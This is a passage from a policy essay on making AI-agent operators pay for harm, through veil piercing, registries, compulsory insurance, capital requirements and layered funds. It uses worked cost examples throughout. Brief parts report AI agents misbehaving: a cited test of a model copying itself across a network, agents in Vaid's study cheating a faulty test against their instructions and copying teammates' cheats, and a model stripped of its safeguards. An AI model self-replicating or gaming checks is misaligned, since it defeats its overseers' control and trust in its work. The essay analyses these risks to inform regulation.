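Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make a company's owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") when the company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when it conceals a fraud. Owners who order a wrong, or who carelessly create a harmful AI, also remain liable for their own conduct. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop these rules aggressively for A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. They add that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they had no practical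 way to prevent would deter nothing.

Veil piercing could work without succeeding every time. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost if victims can make the repair company pay in full in about one case in five. But courts don't always pierce the veil when a company has too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had divided his taxi business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable. A legislature that wanted a more reliable rule could require A-corps to hold minimum capital or insurance.

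Suing the owner for its own carelessness is less useful here, because the neighbour would again have to prove negligence, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument about harm that owners can't prevent also leaves out that an owner who can't make an agent safer can still use it less, or keep the clerk. As in Shavell's model, the owner has a financial reason to do so only if it pays for the remaining harm. Limited liability is therefore poorly suited to the decision to replace an employee, unless the A-corp has enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do.

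### Privacy and the cost to small users

A public list of everyone's agents could reveal a good deal about their owners, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Arbel and colleagues suggest treating credentials like credit cards. A shop can see that a card is valid, while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder and discloses more if the law requires it. Blycha and colleagues similarly propose a "name-blind" register that wouldn't display the contents of instructions or conversations.

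However, Arbel and colleagues also want public records of changes in an A-corp's ownership, like those kept for land. If anyone can look up the owner, hiding the name from a shop gives the owner little protection. Keeping names private would be safer for users, but a victim would need a quick way to get the name, perhaps by showing a court or the registrar evidence of harm.

Registration reduces privacy and also costs money. If it cost $1,000 a year, the repair company would pay ten cents for each of its 10,000 decisions, while someone who used an agent for 20 purchases a year would pay $50 for each. The draft AI AGENT Act counts people who run their own agent as providers, so a hobbyist might have to register with the FTC before using their agent on a large shopping site.

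Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter alternative that would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, or where agents inevitably affect strangers, as in driving. This would exempt most small users. Its coverage of boiler advice would depend on whether the law treated that advice as a safety service or as ordinary customer support.

### Agents that never register

Open-weight models are harder to bring into a registry because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's knowledge. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI model that other people had stripped of most of its safeguards. A registry can't easily stop someone from running such a model at home. It can only make the agent less useful by cutting it off from banks, platforms and sellers of computing power.

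Agents might eventually spread without a human owner. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Blycha and colleagues accept that registration wouldn't stop an agent from taking over a machine, but they argue that registered businesses would refuse to sell the agent computing power or buy its work. They want agents registered from the outset, before a large unregistered population builds up.

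Refusing agents that lack a credential works only when the agent needs something from a business that checks. An agent doesn't need to show a credential to break into a computer or send a false tip to the police. Arbel and colleagues treat an A-corp as having acted only when someone uses its credential. A legislature that adopted this rule would also have to hold owners liable for what their agents do without a credential, or an A-corp could escape liability for the acts its agents concealed.

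An agent can also use its owner's web browser and appear to be a person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't address this. Victims may still be able to identify the user from the account. But a dishonest user could use a stolen account, or pay someone with no assets to register as the agent's owner, so that victims could find the registered owner but recover almost no money.

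### From a name to a payment

The share of harm a company pays for depends on how often victims can trace the harm to it and how much of that traced harm the law makes it pay for. Suppose rivals can trace one in ten break-ins by agents to the companies that ran them, and a registry raises this to nine in ten. If companies have to pay only where carelessness can be proved, and that covers 30% of the traced harm, the registry raises the share they pay for from 3% to 27%. Under strict liability, the share could rise from 10% to 90%. A registry and a strict liability rule are therefore each worth much more when the other is in place.

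A registry can be used to find out whom to sue, so it might change nothing at the claims office, where the neighbour already knows that the repair company ran the agent. Whether the company owes her anything would still depend on the liability rule. On the earlier estimates, the company would go on paying for 6% of the harm, and the agent would still cost it much less than the clerk.

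## Requiring insurance or proof of funds

A victim who traces an agent to its owner and wins in court may still go unpaid because the owner has too little money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this also makes accidents more likely, since a firm has less reason to prevent harm it cannot pay for.

Suppose an operator with $1 million in assets runs AI agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders. The operator is strictly liable. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the operator expects to pay only $10,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. A $20,000 precaution that halves the risk would save society $50,000 a year and the operator only $5,000, so the operator doesn't buy it.

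The precaution would save the operator money only if it had more than $4 million. Under a negligence rule, about $2 million would be enough, because a careful operator would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan raises this insolvency argument for negligence. With $1 million, the operator would skip the precaution under either rule.

The operator is also unlikely to insure itself voluntarily. Full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the operator could otherwise leave uncompensated. Shavell finds that such a firm never buys cover if it cares only about its average costs, and that a firm that dislikes risk buys it only if it has enough assets to protect.

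### What compulsory cover changes

Suppose the law requires the operator to carry $10 million of insurance, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. An insurer that can check whether the operator has taken the precaution charges $100,000 without it and $50,000 with it. The precaution now saves the operator $50,000, so it is worth buying. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and taking the precaution saves the operator nothing.

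A flat premium can even make the operator less careful than it would be without insurance. Suppose a different precaution halves the risk for only $3,000. An uninsured operator would buy it to protect its own $1 million, but a fully insured operator would gain nothing from it. Partial cover can have a similar effect. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium. That person then has only $170,000 to lose in a disaster that exceeds the cover, and so takes less care.

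A flat premium can still improve the choice between employees and agents. Suppose the agents save the operator $80,000 a year compared with employees who would cause none of this harm. The table again uses the $20,000 precaution.

| Rule | Cost of harm to the operator, without the precaution | Cost with the precaution, including its price | Operator's choice | Effect on society, compared with employees |
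|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10,000 | $25,000 | Agents, no precaution | Loses $20,000 |
| Compulsory cover, flat premium | $100,000 | $120,000 | Employees | None |
| Compulsory cover, priced on precautions | $100,000 | $70,000 | Agents with the precaution | Gains $10,000 |

The flat premium stops a harmful replacement, but it also stops a beneficial one, because it doesn't fall when the operator makes its agents safer.

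There is some evidence from motor insurance that being insured can make people less careful. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that insuring more drivers led to more traffic deaths. Workplace insurance looks more encouraging. American states made employers liable for workers' injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) partly credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers for the fall, although machinery was also improving. The two cases fit Shavell's theory fairly well, because an inspector can check whether a machine has a guard more easily than whether a driver is paying attention.

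Insurance also covers only what the law requires a firm to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability will probably not make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If the repair company's agent does $6 of harm per decision and the company pays for 6% of it, as estimated earlier, an insurer would expect to pay 36 cents per decision. Requiring the company to buy insurance would not get the neighbours any of the other $5.64.

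### The terms of a mandate

A legislature first has to decide who must insure. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), an Institute for Law & AI report with co-authors from an insurance group, favours mandates only for certain AI uses. Shavell's later paper suggests how to choose those uses. A mandate tends to do more harm than good when a firm's only victims are customers who understand the risk. The case for one is much stronger when an AI agent gives boiler advice, because a mistake could poison the customer's neighbours.

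The minimum sum matters as much as the mandate. If the law required only $2 million of cover, the operator and its insurer together could pay at most $3 million of a $10 million loss. The precaution would save them $15,000 a year, less than it costs. The operator would have a reason to buy the precaution only if it had more than $3 million of cover, and a victim could count on full payment only if the cover were about $9 million. American laws usually let a firm combine its cover with its own assets to reach the required sum.

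Exclusions in a policy can prevent mandatory insurance from compensating victims. Trout notes that insurers may refuse to pay when the policyholder was grossly negligent or reckless. This gives the policyholder a reason to be careful, but leaves the victim with nothing in some of the worst cases. The law can require the insurer to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the policyholder.

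Proof of cover works best when someone checks it before the activity starts. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that lack insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used this rule to cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the tankers carrying them. Banks and online platforms could similarly refuse AI agents whose owners have no cover, perhaps by checking a registry.

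Some operators will still go uninsured, and some victims will never find out which operator harmed them. A fund can pay in those cases. New Jersey has one for road accidents, to which motor insurers contribute. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a broader fund for AI agents that would compensate victims quickly without requiring them to show that anyone was at fault. But unless contributions depended on risk, careful operators would pay for careless ones, and the fund could compensate victims without making agents any safer.

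### The market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to withdraw the cover that a mandate would require. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's lawyer could void the cover just by mentioning AI.

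AIG filed an exclusion for AI but says it has no current plans to apply it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, issued a form in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In July it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. A company may not notice that its cover has shrunk, because insurers can narrow it through definitions and application questions as well as obvious exclusions, as the law firm Fenwick warns its clients.

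Most older policies neither mention AI agents nor exclude them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from this "silent" cover, which insurers have not priced. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think AIUC's commercial interest has led it to overstate the danger.

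Silent cover may fail when a company replaces an employee with an agent. CSIS reports that security managers are advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may pay when a clerk misuses a computer but not when an agent does.

Losing insurance cover affects rich and poor companies differently. A company with $50 million would have to pay for a $10 million accident itself, so it has more reason to keep its clerks or make its agents safer. A company with $1 million can still lose only $1 million, and its victims lose the rest of the compensation that an insurer might have paid. Exclusions could therefore discourage the use of agents most at the companies best able to compensate people.

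New policies are filling part of the gap. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and a safety standard for agents. It covers up to $50 million per customer and requires certification against its standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million for errors such as invented answers and poor performance. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

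Several of these products would not help the neighbour upstairs. Munich Re's policy pays when an AI system is less accurate than agreed, which protects the company using the system. AXA XL's policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service, as the repair company does. AI developers can't buy enough insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

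Data on losses is limited. CSIS cites 362 publicly tracked AI incidents in 2025, up 55% on 2024, and a 137% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. None of these figures is an accident rate. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, so incidents per dollar of use may well have fallen even though the total rose. To price cover for boiler advice, an insurer needs to know how often the advice goes wrong and what the injuries cost, which can't be worked out from counts of copyright suits and chatbot errors.

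### Can insurers make agents safer?

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues argue that insurers can reward safety by tying premiums to standards and certification. Trout adds that an insurer with many customers gains from research that no single customer would pay for. American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and its mark became a condition of cover.

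The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect much less. They base their doubts in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) on two decades of cyber insurance. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

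Cyber insurers also struggled to judge their customers' risk. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and competition discouraged closer inspection, since a customer could go to an insurer that asked for less information. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that improved their security often saved nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to judge, because experts don't yet agree on which safeguards work. They make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes by self-driving cars.

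Trout replies that a new risk never has a loss history, and that insurers can test an AI system directly and cheaply, unlike a nuclear reactor. Even so, by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout also says that cyber insurers have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic controls such as a second login step.

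Premiums don't have to be very accurate to help. The operator's $20,000 precaution is worth buying if the insurer passes on just over 40% of the $50,000 that the precaution saves. An insurer could also avoid calculating a discount by refusing to cover anyone without the precaution. The bigger problem is telling a real safeguard from one that is documented but not used. A mandate may make this harder, because a company that only wants a certificate will look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

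Trout also argues that even crude premiums restrain activity, since they rise with the scale of a company's operations. This is true of a developer whose whole business is AI. But the repair company would pay the same revenue-based premium whether clerks or agents answered the phone, so the premium wouldn't affect that choice. To do so, it would have to depend on how much work the agents do. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get this information from the companies that supply the models.

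Both sides warn that insurers can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. To avoid creating evidence of negligence, cyber insurers' lawyers have kept investigators' findings from policyholders, who therefore couldn't learn what went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff would require companies to report AI incidents. Trout also supports reporting, and would add strict liability for catastrophes so that insurers couldn't save money by disputing fault.

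Official certificates could create a similar problem. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a company is not liable for the kinds of harm a licensed verifier had checked for, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a risk. Even if the agent was no safer, the certificate would lower the company's premium because victims would win less often. CSIS regards the bill as a model for other states. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored CSIS's research.

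### When many agents fail together

Insurance works best when accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators like the one above and collects $100 million a year in premiums. If their accidents are independent, about ten happen in a typical year, and there are almost never more than 20. The premiums plus $100 million in reserve would nearly always cover the claims. If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, the reserve adds $5,000 to each operator's premium.

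If all 1,000 use the same model and one fault makes them all fail at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Holding enough in reserve for that year would add almost $500,000 to each premium, five times the expected harm, and would stop many worthwhile uses of agents. This is a practical concern because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude failures by those suppliers for now. That would keep insurers solvent, but it would remove cover for the accident that hurts the most people.

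Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

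Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated after three more rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

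An insurer that tested one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the risk from a team. But the results varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The agents also shared records as colleagues would, so the study is better evidence about many failures inside one company than about failures that spread between companies.

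When one company's agents repeat a mistake, its insurance cover still depends on how the policy counts events. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million for each event, and a team of agents copies one piece of bad advice and poisons 20 households, causing $2 million of harm to each. The victims receive $40 million if the policy counts this as 20 events, but only $10 million between them if it counts it as one. A mandate would need to define an event for its minimum sum to mean much.

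### Capital, bonds, parent companies and public money

A legislature could require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance. An operator with $5 million would buy the $20,000 precaution because it would reduce its own expected losses by $25,000, and no insurer would have to check that it had done so. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the insured take, but that either can be better when they can't.

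A minimum capital requirement has two drawbacks. It shuts out an operator that has $1 million and could easily afford a $50,000 premium. It also leaves the larger operator with too much reason to use agents. With the precaution, the agents cost that operator $45,000 a year, including expected payments, but cost society $70,000. If the agents saved $60,000 compared with employees, the operator would use them and society would lose $10,000.

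A bond is similar, except that the operator sets the money aside or pays someone else to guarantee it. This stops an owner from emptying the company before a victim sues, as could happen under a capital rule that regulators check only once a year. But tying up $5 million is expensive for a small firm with a low risk of an accident.

When the operator has a rich parent company, making the parent liable costs less. A parent with $50 million would expect to pay the full $100,000, so it would order its subsidiary to take the precaution. Shavell notes that this works only if the parent can control the subsidiary. Parent liability does nothing about independent operators with few assets, and if a legislature relied on it alone, more of the work might go to them.

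Only governments can pay for the largest disasters, but a government guarantee can make firms careless if it costs them nothing. American nuclear law reduces this problem by layering coverage. Each reactor's operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government provides a backstop beyond both. Because operators share the second layer, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors. Trout proposes a related arrangement for AI developers, a jointly owned mutual insurer.

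The nuclear scheme covers about 100 reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built the same few AI models into millions of business processes. A shared layer therefore looks more practical for the few leading developers than for everyone who uses their agents. Even layered coverage has a limit, and Noema points out that a company facing harm large enough to bankrupt it and exhaust any policy has no financial reason to stop that harm from growing. Safety rules can directly require precautions against such disasters, but a company that only has to follow the rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains.

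### Asking for quotes

An assessor can find out what a mandate would do by asking insurers to price the same work done by employees, by agents, and by agents with the precaution in place. In the operator's case, accurate quotes for this risk would be $0, $100,000 and $50,000, respectively.

If the quotes for agents with and without the precaution differ by more than the precaution costs, the mandate gives the operator a reason to be careful. If they are the same but higher than the quote for employees, the mandate discourages replacement without making the agents safer. If all three quotes are the same, the mandate only guarantees that victims get paid. In that case the operator no longer risks even its own $1 million, so it has less reason than before to choose the safer worker.
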